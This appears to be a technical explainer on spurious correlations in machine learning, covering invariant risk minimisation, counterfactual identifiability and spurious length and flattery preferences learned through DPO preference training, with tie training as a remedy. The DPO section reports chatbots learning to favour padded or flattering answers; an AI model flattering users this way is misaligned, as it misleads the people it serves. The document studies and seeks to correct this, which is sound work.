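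Here R^e is the expected loss in environment e. The problem has two levels because each constraint requires finding the best classifier in one environment. For squared error and cross-entropy, the constraint means that the average label among examples with the same value of Φ must be the same in every environment.

In the two-bit version of ColoredMNIST, labels are +1 or −1, and colour matches the label 90% of the time in training environment A and 80% of the time in environment B. If Φ keeps only colour, the average label among images whose colour indicates +1 is 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B, so no single classifier can be optimal in both. The same problem arises if Φ keeps both colour and shape, because the averages when both indicate +1 are 0.93 and 0.85. If Φ keeps only shape, the average when shape indicates +1 is 0.5 in both environments. Kamath and colleagues show that only two predictors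 satisfy the constraint, one that outputs 0.5 or −0.5 according to shape and one that always outputs 0. The shape predictor has the lower loss, so it is the solution.

Refitting a classifier in every environment after each change to Φ would be impractical for a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation, IRMv1, in which Φ outputs the prediction itself and the classifier is a single number w that multiplies the output. They fix w at 1 and penalise the network if another value would be better:

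$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R^e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right]$$

A predictor that follows colour and outputs 0.7 or −0.7 is underconfident in environment A and overconfident in environment B. With half the squared error as the loss, the derivatives are −0.07 and 0.07, and their squares sum to 0.0098. For the shape predictor, both derivatives are zero. But the colour predictor has the lower total loss before the penalty, 0.51 compared with 0.75, so the shape predictor has the lower loss with the penalty added only if λ is above about 24.

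On the full images, the IRMv1 networks of Arjovsky and colleagues scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test environment, where ERM scored 17.1%. However, they chose the IRMv1 settings using accuracy in both the training and test environments. Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 random settings and squared loss. IRMv1 still did much better than ERM overall, but the settings that looked best on the training environments gave a network with a higher test loss than always outputting 0.

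### What the gradient penalty misses

The constraint in the ideal objective applies to each value of the representation separately, but the penalty checks only whether scaling all the outputs by the same factor would reduce the loss. Kamath and colleagues show how much this difference matters with an example in which shape is more reliable. Shape indicates the wrong label 10% of the time, while colour does so 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

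| Predictor | Output when shape and colour indicate +1 | Output when only shape indicates +1 | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Ideal IRM objective | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Lowest training loss with zero penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The predictor in the last row depends on colour more than ERM does, yet its penalty is exactly zero. In the first training environment, it is overconfident when shape and colour agree, with an output of 0.96 where the average label is 0.95, and underconfident when they disagree, with 0.29 where the average is 0.38. These two errors cancel when all outputs are scaled together. They also cancel for any other rate of colour errors, including the 90% of the test environment, so the penalty stays at zero even if more environments of this kind are added. Increasing λ makes the dependence on colour worse because it moves the solution from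 the first row towards the last.

All three predictors follow shape when the features disagree, so they have the same accuracy and differ only in confidence. The effect was also weaker in trained networks, where IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss.

A very large λ causes another difficulty with real samples. When Kamath and colleagues changed the error rates of three environments by at most half a percentage point, as chance might, the only predictor with zero penalty was the one that always outputs 0. So λ has to be large enough to affect what the network learns, but not so large that it forces the network to eliminate accidental differences between environments. They knew of no principled way to choose it.

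### Too few environments

ColoredMNIST has one spurious feature and two training environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed what happens when there are more spurious features. In their model, the label causes all the features. Given the label, the features are normally distributed. The core features have the same distribution in every environment, while the mean of each spurious feature varies. The network's input is a mixture of the features, and there is unlimited data from each environment.

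If the mixture and the representation are linear, the ideal IRM objective recovers the best invariant predictor only when there are more environments than spurious dimensions. Otherwise, some combination of spurious features looks stable. Suppose there are two spurious features with independent noise of variance 1. Their averages for the label +1 are 1 and 2 in one environment and 2 and 1 in the other, with opposite signs for the label −1. Each feature's average changes between environments, but their sum averages 3 in both for the label +1. A classifier can lower its training loss by giving the sum the same weight in both environments, so the IRM solution includes it. In a new environment where the averages for the label +1 are −1 and −1, the sum favours the wrong label.

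A third training environment with averages of 1 and 1 would show that the sum varies, because its average there is 2, and no other combination would pass in all three. Each additional environment thus removes about one dimension, as each independent matched pair does in the method of Bai and colleagues, but it requires an entire dataset rather than two examples. Removing 20 spurious dimensions takes 20 exact pairs or 21 environments, and photographs probably have far more than 20 such dimensions.

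For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that even with many environments, the objective can fail to rule out a predictor that relies on spurious features. They construct one that uses only core features for inputs close to the training environments and behaves like ERM everywhere else. Its penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious dimensions grows, so in practice it would look invariant. In a sufficiently different environment where the spurious correlations are reversed, it misclassifies nearly everything. The proof does not show that training would tend to find such a predictor.

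### When a cause of the label is unobserved

Even with enough environments, a stable mechanism does not always produce a stable predictor. Suppose smoking raises the risk of a disease from 10% to 50%, and doctors record whether each patient smokes but get it wrong for a tenth of smokers and a tenth of non-smokers. In a region where half the people smoke, a patient recorded as a smoker has a 46% risk of the disease. In a region where only a tenth smoke, the risk is 30%, because a larger share of the patients recorded as smokers don't smoke. The effect of smoking and the way doctors record it are the same in both regions, but IRM would penalise a network for using the record.

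Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, distinguish three ways in which environments can differ when a hidden variable U is a cause of the label:

- If only the link between U and a spurious feature changes, the core features still predict the label in the same way, and IRM can work.
- If the effect of U on the label changes, no stable relation is left to find, and IRM systematically fails.
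- If U becomes more or less common, as smoking does in the example, IRM can succeed only if the input contains enough other information whose relation to the label is stable.

When the label causes the input, as in film reviews, a change in label frequencies has a similar effect, so IRM would also treat useful phrases as unstable.

IRM can work even when some causes are hidden. In half of the set-ups that Arjovsky and colleagues simulated, a hidden variable influenced the label and both kinds of feature. IRM estimated the weights of the causal features more accurately than ERM did in all of these set-ups.

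### Shortcuts in text

In November 2026, Grunenwald and colleagues tested whether IRM's success depends on how a spurious correlation arises. They used three tasks: predicting whether readers found a book review helpful, sorting news articles into four topics, and telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. For each task, they created the spurious correlation in three ways. In one, the label determined which meaningless word, such as "moon" or "sun", they inserted throughout the text. In another, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. In the last, they selected texts so that, for example, most romances had long descriptions and most thrillers short ones.

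The correlation typically held in 70% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other, and was reversed at test. ERM and IRMv1 each trained the same kind of linear classifier on features from DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019 whose weights stayed fixed. The table gives test accuracy for ERM, then IRMv1.

| Source of the correlation | Book reviews | News | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
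| Label determines the word | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRMv1 did better in all nine cases, though it was 2 to 12 percentage points less accurate on data resembling the training set. But Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ by its accuracy on reversed data, which a developer could not do without knowing the new distribution. The gains with a hidden common cause are also less certain than they appear in the table. In the search for λ, which covered several levels of label noise and correlation strength, ERM scored higher than every version of IRMv1 in all twelve results for this kind of correlation.

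They then turned to a correlation that already existed, between gender and profession in online biographies. In the two training environments, 99% and 80% of the people had the gender that is more common in their profession, and in the test data nobody did. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, accuracy rose from 43% with ERM to 79% with IRMv1. For attorneys and paralegals, whose biographies are the most alike, it rose from 8% to 47%, which is still below chance.

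Names that already carry a meaning were harder to suppress. In film reviews, Grunenwald and colleagues inserted "Morgan Freeman" mostly into favourable reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly into unfavourable ones. After ERM training, inserting the misleading name at test lowered accuracy by 18.6 points. IRMv1 reduced this drop to 14.6 points with λ = 10 and to 4.9 points with λ = 100, but the stronger penalty also lowered overall test accuracy from 73.9% to 70.4%. The 4.9-point drop is an average of a 14.8-point drop on unfavourable reviews and a 5.1-point rise on favourable ones, as though the model had come to treat "Adam Sandler" as a sign of praise.

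In all these experiments, researchers built the environments to differ in the correlation that IRM was supposed to remove. Grunenwald and colleagues cite an earlier study of MNLI in which IRM helped when the environments were built this way but did little when they were different genres of text.

### How different the environments have to be

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, measure how much environments differ and relate this to the amount of data needed. They assume that the d-dimensional input consists of a core part with k dimensions and a spurious part with the other d − k. The task is to find the core part. Their measure of separation is

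$$\gamma=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_j\big(\max_e\mu_{e,j}(x)-\min_e\mu_{e,j}(x)\big)^2\Big]}$$

where μ_{e,j}(x) is the average of spurious feature j in environment e among examples whose core part is x. In words, γ is the typical size of the largest gap between environments in any one spurious feature. Suppose a single spurious feature equals 0.9Y plus noise in one environment and 0.5Y plus noise in another. If the part of Y that the core features predict has variance 1, then γ is 0.4.

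Zhou and colleagues get their main statistical result for environments that differ only in these multiples of Y. If the multiples are the same everywhere, all the environments have the same distribution, and no amount of data can identify the core part. Otherwise, the number of examples needed from each of the |E| environments is proportional to

$$n^*\propto\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

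The numerator is the number of quantities needed to specify a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. With fewer than n\*/2 examples per environment, every method has a large worst-case error. With more than 2n\*, at least one method has a squared error that falls in proportion to 1/(n|E|γ²).

The square appears for the same reason as in a comparison of two averages, where detecting a gap half as large takes four times as much data. The total data across environments, n\*|E|, depends on γ but not on the number of environments. With one spurious feature, eight similar environments with γ = 0.2 therefore need 16 times as much data in total as two environments with γ = 0.8.

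A few diverse environments are enough only if their differences cover every spurious direction. A large γ can come from a single feature while the others hardly vary. The general condition for identifying the core part therefore requires at least d − k + 1 environments, as in the linear result of Rosenfeld and colleagues. Fewer can be enough if the spurious variation has a simpler structure.

When Zhou and colleagues raised γ from 0.1 to 0.6 in simulations with 4 core features among 20, the share of core features correctly identified rose from 20%, the level expected from random choice, to 100%. Their results on images are harder to interpret. On Waterbirds, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 74% with low diversity to 86% with high diversity, but ERM's rose even more, from 68% to 84%. The high-diversity version also had a much weaker overall correlation between bird and background.

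Before blaming the training method, a developer can run a check suggested by the theory. They can train an ordinary network, calculate how strongly each of its internal features correlates with the label in each environment, and compare these correlations across environments. If the correlations barely vary, data from a new kind of source is likely to help more than additional data from the existing ones.

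### Identifiable but possibly infeasible to find

Even with enough diverse data, finding the core part could take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct a case with a single core direction v, which combines a few of the input's many coordinates. The label depends on these coordinates only through v. They then add one spurious coordinate, which equals a multiple of the label plus noise. The multiple differs between environments, and two environments are enough.

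To find v, one can score each candidate direction. The score rises with how well the direction predicts the label and falls with how much its covariance with the label varies between environments. The core direction has the highest score, so it is identifiable. The number of examples needed to estimate the scores grows only polynomially (no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size), but the number of directions to try grows exponentially. Zhou and colleagues prove that any polynomial-time method for finding v approximately would also solve an underlying sparse-recovery problem, which involves finding a few relevant coordinates among many.

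Zhou and colleagues assume that this sparse-recovery problem is infeasible, motivated by the *planted clique* problem. There, each pair of m points in a graph is linked with probability one half, then all missing links within a small group are added, and the task is to find the group. The standard conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this when the group is much smaller than √m. But Zhou and colleagues do not derive their assumption from this conjecture, and they point out that their problem is easy if each relevant coordinate correlates with the label on its own. Averaging each coordinate's product with the label then identifies the relevant ones. Their theorem therefore applies only to harder versions of the problem.

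The construction is also less informative about spurious correlations than the paper's title might suggest. The spurious coordinate is easy to detect because its covariance with the label differs between environments. The only difficulty is finding v among the other coordinates, whose distribution is the same in every environment. This difficulty would remain if there were no spurious coordinate.

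Zhou and colleagues stress that the result concerns the worst case. They list conditions under which efficient methods work, such as when core and spurious features are uncorrelated within each environment, which lets each feature be tested separately. Another is that spurious features can be identified by correlations that change between environments, a condition they think ColoredMNIST and Waterbirds approximately satisfy. In simulations designed to include many nearly invariant spurious features, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best efficient method they tried.

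## When auxiliary distributions determine the mechanism

Comparing environments can show which features keep the same relation to the label, but the answer to a counterfactual question depends on the mechanism that produced a particular example. Two models can make the same predictions for every observation and experiment and still imply opposite answers to a counterfactual question.

### Two coins

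Let X and U be independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, and suppose that nobody can see U. Compare two mechanisms for a third variable Y:

$$\text{Model A: } Y := U \qquad\qquad \text{Model B: } Y := X \oplus U$$

The sign ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of the two coins is 1, and 0 otherwise.

| U | Model A, X = 0 | Model A, X = 1 | Model B, X = 0 | Model B, X = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
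| 0 | Y = 0 | Y = 0 | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
| 1 | Y = 1 | Y = 1 | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |

In both models, Y is 1 half the time whatever the value of X, so all four combinations of X and Y are equally common. Forcing X to take some value does not affect U, so Y is still 1 half the time. Suppose X = 0 and Y = 1 in a particular case. Then U = 1 in both models. If X had been 1, Y would still have been 1 in model A, but it would have been 0 in model B.

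Judea Pearl gives a medical version in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*. X is a treatment and Y is death, and in a randomised trial half the treated patients and half the untreated patients die. In model A, the treatment affects nobody. In model B, it kills half the patients and saves the other half. Pearl notes that the two models can be told apart if each patient's response persists over time. Doctors could then treat the untreated survivors, who would all live under model A and all die under model B.

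This test works because it shows the same U with both values of X, which is a counterfactual pair. If Y were a classifier's output and X the nuisance variable, model A would be counterfactually invariant, and model B's output would change whenever X changed. Fawkes and Evans found these two extremes for a classifier that outputs 1 half the time.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that such disagreements are the norm. They sort causal questions into three layers: observations, interventions and counterfactuals. By their causal hierarchy theorem, for almost every model with finitely many discrete variables, the answers at one layer don't determine all the answers at the layer above. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability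 of being an exception.

There are exceptions, such as when Y simply copies X. Experiments show this, and no hidden noise remains for a counterfactual to depend on. Bareinboim and colleagues also stress that causal inference is still possible despite the theorem, which shows that inference needs assumptions as well as lower-layer data. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes such assumptions as restrictions on the set of possible models, which can rule out models that would give a different answer.

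A more powerful network cannot replace these assumptions. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) studies causal models in which each mechanism is a neural network that takes the variable's causes and random noise as input. It proves that such a model can reproduce any discrete causal model at all three layers. But training the model to match observations almost never determines its predictions about interventions, because other parameter settings match the observations equally well but give different predictions. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the hierarchy theorem to high-level variables computed from low-level ones.

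### A known graph is not enough

One natural assumption is that the causal graph is known and has no hidden common causes. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models*, show that counterfactuals can remain undetermined even then. In their example, T is 0 or 1, and the noise U is spread evenly between 0 and 1:

$$\text{Model C: } Y := \begin{cases} U & \text{if } T=1\\ U-1 & \text{if } T=0\end{cases} \qquad \text{Model D: } Y := \begin{cases} U & \text{if } T=1\\ -U & \text{if } T=0\end{cases}$$

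When T is 0, both models spread Y evenly between −1 and 0, so they fit the same data. Suppose we observe T = 0 and Y = −0.2. Model C implies that U = 0.8, so Y would have been 0.8 if T had been 1. Model D implies that U = 0.2, so Y would have been 0.2.

The ambiguity disappears if we also assume that Y is a single number that always rises with the noise, whatever the values of its causes. Changing the causes then cannot change how cases rank. A Y of −0.2 is higher than 80% of the values that occur with T = 0, so its counterfactual must be higher than 80% of the values that occur with T = 1, which makes it 0.8. Model D violates the assumption because its ranking reverses when T changes. Preserving ranks amounts to setting ρ, the correlation in Silva's counterexample, to 1.

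Ranking no longer helps when the noise has several dimensions, for example two independent standard normal variables. Rotating such a pair does not change its distribution, so a second model can rotate the noise for some values of the causes and not for others. This second model fits the data as well as the original but matches cases to different counterfactuals.

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman suggest measuring this freedom by training a second model that fits the data as well as the first but whose counterfactuals differ from the first's as much as possible. In a simulation of the thickness and brightness of handwritten digits, where the rank assumption held, any difference in the counterfactuals immediately worsened the fit. In a simulation with two-dimensional noise, the counterfactuals could differ substantially without worsening the fit. The difference was about as large as the error from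 predicting that the intervention changed nothing.

### Two auxiliary environments

In May 2026, Montagna and Locatello proved in *Causal learning with the invariance principle* that three environments, one base and two auxiliary, can be enough to determine the graph, the mechanisms and the counterfactual answers. The mechanisms are the same in all three, but the noise distributions differ. They compare this setup to a natural experiment in which New Jersey raised its minimum wage and Pennsylvania did not, while wages affected employment in the same way in both states.

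With two variables, the task is to discover which one causes the other. Suppose that in truth

$$X_1 := S_1, \qquad X_2 := F(X_1,S_2)$$

where the noise terms S₁ and S₂ are independent. Because F is invertible in its noise, S₂ is some function g(X₁, X₂). The log-density of the data in environment e is then

$$\log p^e(x_1,x_2)=\log p_1^e(s_1)+\log p_2^e(s_2)+\log\left|\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_2}\right|$$

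The last term, the volume term, accounts for how F stretches or compresses the noise. It is the same in every environment because F is, so it cancels when we subtract one environment from the base. What remains is a function of s₁ plus a function of s₂, which we can write as a_e(s₁) + b_e(s₂). Its derivatives with respect to the data are

$$\Delta^e_1 = a_e'(s_1)+b_e'(s_2)\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_1}, \qquad \Delta^e_2 = b_e'(s_2)\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_2}$$

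Statisticians call the derivative of a log-density its *score function*, so these are differences between scores. The second one still contains a factor from the mechanism, ∂g/∂x₂, which may depend on both variables. Dividing the result for the first auxiliary environment by the result for the second cancels this factor:

$$R_2=\frac{\Delta^1_2}{\Delta^2_2}=\frac{b_1'(s_2)}{b_2'(s_2)}$$

So R₂ depends only on S₂ and is independent of X₁. R₁, the corresponding ratio for the first variable, generally depends on both noise terms and so is not independent of X₂. Both ratios can be computed from the three data distributions without knowing the causal direction. Testing whether each ratio is independent of the other variable then shows which variable is the effect.

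For example, let X₂ := X₁ + S₂, with normally distributed noise of mean 0. A model in which X₂ causes X₁ would fit the data from any one environment equally well.

| Environment | Variance of S₁ | Variance of S₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 1 |
| First auxiliary | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Second auxiliary | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Here R₂ is 2 for every data point, so it is independent of X₁. R₁ equals (s₁ − 2s₂)/(3s₁ − s₂), which is −0.5 when X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2, and −3 when X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 3. R₁ is not independent of X₂, so X₂ must be the effect.

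In a larger graph, a variable's ratio is independent of all the other variables exactly when that variable causes none of them. Repeatedly finding and removing such a variable gives the whole causal order. Two auxiliary environments are enough for any number of variables, whereas even linear IRM needs more environments than there are spurious dimensions. But this method starts with the causal variables already separated, while IRM has to find its features in a mixture.

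### From the graph to counterfactuals

The proof needs the environments only to find the causal order. After that, it uses the same ranking argument as before. Each variable has one noise term, and the mechanism is smooth and invertible on a connected domain, so the variable either always rises with its noise or always falls. Any other model that fits the data can differ only in how it labels the values of each noise term, which does not affect counterfactual answers. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023) had already shown this for known graphs, and *CAFE* (2026) proves a similar result for its own restricted class of models.

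The theorem does not cover the two coins, because a coin's values do not form a connected set. Model B is invertible for each value of X, but Y rises with U when X is 0 and falls with U when X is 1. An auxiliary environment can still distinguish the two models. If U is 1 in 70% of cases there, model A predicts that Y is 1 in 70% of cases for both values of X. Model B predicts 70% when X is 0 and 30% when X is 1.

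This comparison depends on U being a single coin. In the medical version, suppose the death rate in the auxiliary environment is 70% both with and without treatment, as model A predicts. The same rates would arise if 40% of patients died regardless, 30% died only if treated and 30% died only if untreated. Treatment would then determine survival for 60% of patients. Invertibility rules out this explanation, because a treated patient's death would not reveal whether they belonged to the first group or the second.

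### How realistic the assumptions are

Invertibility is thus a strong assumption about individuals. It requires a single number to summarise everything unrecorded about how a patient responds, and it means no treatment can change how patients rank. If the response depends on both how well a patient absorbs a drug and how sensitive they are to it, a higher dose could easily change the ranking. Montagna and Locatello point out that the additive noise models common in earlier work are even more restrictive.

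The theorem also excludes hidden common causes and selection, two of the main sources of spurious correlations. If a hidden variable affects both noise terms, the log-density no longer splits into a separate part for each, so R₂ can depend on both. A selection rule that is the same in every environment cancels from the score differences, but it can make S₁ and S₂ dependent within the selected data, and then the independence test may fail. *Score matching through the roof* (2024) shows that if the noise is additive, scores can reveal some, but not all, direct effects despite hidden variables.

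Montagna and Locatello acknowledge that requiring every noise term to shift is demanding for large graphs, but they show that violations can be detected from the data. ColoredMNIST does not meet this requirement, because its environments differ only in how often colour disagrees with the label. The environments must also shift the noise in different ways. If the variances in the second auxiliary environment above were 2/3 and 1/2, both ratios would equal 2 everywhere, and the test could not distinguish cause from effect. Montagna and Locatello prove that such coincidences have probability zero in a broad class of models, but with limited data a near coincidence could be almost as harmful.

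The causal variables must also be known, because the method needs a dataset with a column for each one, such as wages and employment. A dataset of photographs has a column for each pixel but none for the bird or the background.

### Tests on synthetic data

Montagna and Locatello turned the proof into an algorithm, MCD, and tested it on random graphs with 3 to 20 variables. They drew 3,000 observations from each of three environments and generated the mechanisms either as linear functions or with random neural networks. They measured error as the share of true causal links that the estimated order ruled out, which is about 0.5 for guessing. MCD's error was about 0.1 with 3 variables and 0.3 with 20.

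Four established methods did no better than guessing. But these methods are designed for a single dataset with additive noise, so the comparison does not show how MCD compares with other methods that use several environments. Using five or seven environments did not clearly improve MCD's accuracy, which fits the theory. Increasing the observations per environment from 1,000 to 2,000 helped, but increasing them to 3,000 made little further difference.

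The experiments measured only the causal order, not whether the method recovers mechanisms or answers counterfactual questions correctly. Montagna and Locatello left applications to real data for future work.

### Isolating content from style

For images, matched pairs can help to find the variables. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) analyses a common way to train networks without labels. A program makes altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping it or distorting its colours, and the network learns to represent the copies alike.

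They assume that an unknown smooth and invertible function f produces each image from two groups of hidden variables. Alterations never change the *content* c, but they can change the *style* s:

$$x=f(c,s), \qquad \tilde{x}=f(c,\tilde{s})$$

Content may influence style, so the two can be correlated. If style does not influence content, the altered image is a counterfactual version of the original, showing the same content with a different style.

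One of their theorems concerns a network g trained to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x)-g(\tilde{x})\rVert^2-H(g(x))$$

The first term penalises differences between the two representations, which discourages g from using style. A constant output would also make this term zero, so the second term rewards high entropy H, a measure of how widely the outputs spread. Under the theorem's assumptions, and with as many outputs as there are content variables, the best g encodes all the content and no style. This is a nonlinear counterpart to removing the directions in which matched pairs differ, as Bai and colleagues do.

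The alterations alone determine what counts as content. If they never change the background, the background counts as content, even if it is misleading. If they distort colours, the network learns to discard colour, even when colour distinguishes two species of bird.

The theorem also recovers the content only as a whole. The network's outputs may be any invertible function of the content variables, so a single output could mix a bird's shape with its size. The outputs therefore do not provide the separate causal variables that Montagna and Locatello's method requires.

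### From identifiable mechanisms to trained networks

Identifiability concerns models that fit the distributions exactly, which generally requires unlimited data. With limited data, models that give opposite counterfactual answers can fit almost equally well. Suppose we know that U is 1 more than half the time in an auxiliary environment, and we want to choose between models A and B. Choosing correctly 95% of the time takes about 15 observations with X = 1 if U is 1 in 70% of cases, but about 6,800 if U is 1 in only 51%.

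Even with enough data, training may not find the right model. The search can be computationally infeasible, as in the worst case that Zhou and colleagues construct, or it can stop at a poor solution. An ordinary image classifier also has no separate mechanisms or noise terms, so it need not satisfy the assumptions that make the answer unique.

Identifying a mechanism also doesn't determine which features a classifier will use. Even if we knew every mechanism in ColoredMNIST, ERM on its two training environments would still produce a network that relies on colour. But a trained network is easier to examine than a patient, because we can give it both versions of an example and compare its outputs.

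## Ties in preference training for language models

Developers train chatbots on human choices between pairs of answers, and these choices can also contain spurious correlations. If the better answers tend to be longer, or to agree more with the user, length and flattery predict the annotator's choice. They are spurious because padding an answer or adding a compliment does not improve it.

The counterpart of a matched pair here is a *tie*, two equally good answers that differ in some irrelevant respect.

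### From comparisons to a linear equation

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot on these comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. For a prompt x with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

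Here π is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model it started from, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The number β controls how close the model stays to its starting point. The quantity inside σ is the *margin*, which is positive if training has multiplied the preferred answer's probability by a larger factor than the rejected one's.

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, ICML 2026) analyses DPO for a model whose log-probability for an answer is, up to a constant, a weighted sum of the answer's features. Let Δφ be the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's, and let θ be the change in the weights since the start of training. The margin is then βθᵀΔφ, and DPO becomes logistic regression on feature differences. A linear reward model has the same loss with β = 1 and no starting weights, so the analysis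 also applies to it.

For small margins, σ(z) is close to 1/2 + z/4. With this approximation, the average gradient of the loss is

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\mu+\frac{\beta^2}{4}\Sigma\theta, \qquad \mu=\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi],\quad \Sigma=\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top]$$

and training comes to rest where

$$\Sigma\theta=\frac{2}{\beta}\mu$$

With one core feature c and one spurious feature s, both scaled so that their differences have a mean square of 1, the solution for the spurious weight is

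$$\theta_s=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_s-\rho\,\mu_c}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is the average product of the two differences. The term with μ_s is the *mean bias*, which arises when preferred answers are longer on average. The term with ρμ_c is *leakage*, which arises when length and quality vary together.

Moya and colleagues prove that if either source is present, the spurious weight is nonzero for all but exceptional combinations of μ and Σ. As with ColoredMNIST, more data from the same distribution would not fix this. Part of the error on new data shrinks as the dataset grows, but the part caused by the change in distribution remains.

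### When the two sources cancel

The exceptional combinations include an ordinary case. In the Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of noisy choices, an annotator picks the first of two answers with probability σ(wᵀd), where d is the difference between the answers' features and w contains the annotator's weights. Suppose the annotator uses only core features, so the spurious part of w is zero, and the answers appear in random order.

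If the annotator picks the first answer, Δφ equals d, and otherwise it equals −d. Averaging over the two outcomes gives

$$\mu=\mathbb{E}\big[(2\sigma(w^\top d)-1)\,d\big]\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[dd^\top]\,w=\tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma w$$

The last step holds because reversing the sign of d leaves ddᵀ unchanged. If Σ is invertible, substituting this μ into the equilibrium gives θ = w/β. The spurious weight is therefore zero, no matter how strongly length and quality correlate.

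For example, let ρ = 0.6 and β = 1, and let the annotator give quality a weight of 0.5 and length a weight of 0. Preferred answers then lead by 0.25 in quality and by 0.15 in length. The mean bias contributes 0.47 to the weight on length, and leakage contributes −0.47.

The result also holds when margins are not small. DPO fits a logistic model to the annotator's choices, which themselves follow a logistic model in the same features, so with unlimited data the exact optimum is still w/β.

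In their proof, Moya and colleagues acknowledge that exact cancellation is possible but set it aside because it has probability zero. That would be right if μ and Σ could vary independently, but the same choices produce both, and under this model of choice they always cancel. The paper assumes that changing the spurious features would not change anyone's preference, and sets the spurious part of its ground-truth weights to zero. With Bradley–Terry choices, those assumptions imply that DPO learns no spurious weight.

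A post about the paper, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026), makes the stronger claim that preference training makes models care about every feature that correlates with true value in training. The post assumes that labels are never wrong, which excludes noisy choices, but the claim can fail even without noise. If the feature differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero and the better answer always wins, μ is still a multiple of Σw, and the linear equation still gives a spurious weight of zero.

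Correlation between core and spurious features is therefore not sufficient. As with the "purely spurious" associations of Veitch and colleagues, it matters whether the spurious feature carries information about the choice that the core features lack.

### What does produce spurious weight

Several departures from this case do make a model rely on spurious features, and the paper's own experiments contain most of them.

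Annotators may simply like long answers. In one simulation, the annotator gives weight to spurious features, and DPO learns those weights because they truly explain the annotator's choices. Whether length counts as spurious in that case depends on what the developer wants from the model.

The core features may also be poor measures of quality. In the paper's neural-network experiment, a hidden number determines how good each option is. Each of the ten core features equals that number plus noise that varies as much as the number does, while one of the spurious features is an almost noiseless multiple of it. The best prediction therefore relies on the spurious feature, as it relies on colour in ColoredMNIST. Real reward models could easily have the same problem, since it is harder to tell whether a long technical answer is correct than to notice that it is long and confident.

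Some features may never vary separately. In a reward-model experiment with five items, the spurious feature changes only when one particular core feature changes by the same amount. The data then determine only the sum of the two weights, and gradient descent starting from zero weights splits that sum equally between them. The theorem does not cover this case because it requires Σ to be invertible.

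Finally, training may stop early or penalise large weights. The first gradient step is proportional to μ, so it raises the weight on length whenever preferred answers are longer. The weight on length comes back down only later, as the weight on quality grows. In a simulation with correlated features and an annotator who uses only core features, the spurious weights overshoot and then drift downwards, but they end above the predicted values. Moya and colleagues attribute this to margins too large for the approximation. Since the exact optimum is also zero, unfinished training and sampling error are likelier explanations.

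In a linear simulation with up to 50,000 pairs, accuracy stayed just below chance when the spurious correlation was reversed. This is hard to reconcile with the derivation, because the stated rule for the labels uses core features alone. The simulation capped the size of the weights, which can shift some weight onto correlated features, but for normally distributed features this would not push accuracy below one half. Presumably the spurious features carried extra information about the labels, for instance because the simulation generated them from the labels.

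### How ties shrink the spurious weights

Tie training adds tied pairs to the ordinary comparisons without changing the loss function. Since neither answer in a tied pair is better, the labels are balanced, either by flipping a coin to choose which answer to label as preferred or by including the pair twice, once in each order.

If the model's margin on a tie is m, the average loss over the two orders is

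$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big]\approx\log 2+\frac{m^2}{8}$$

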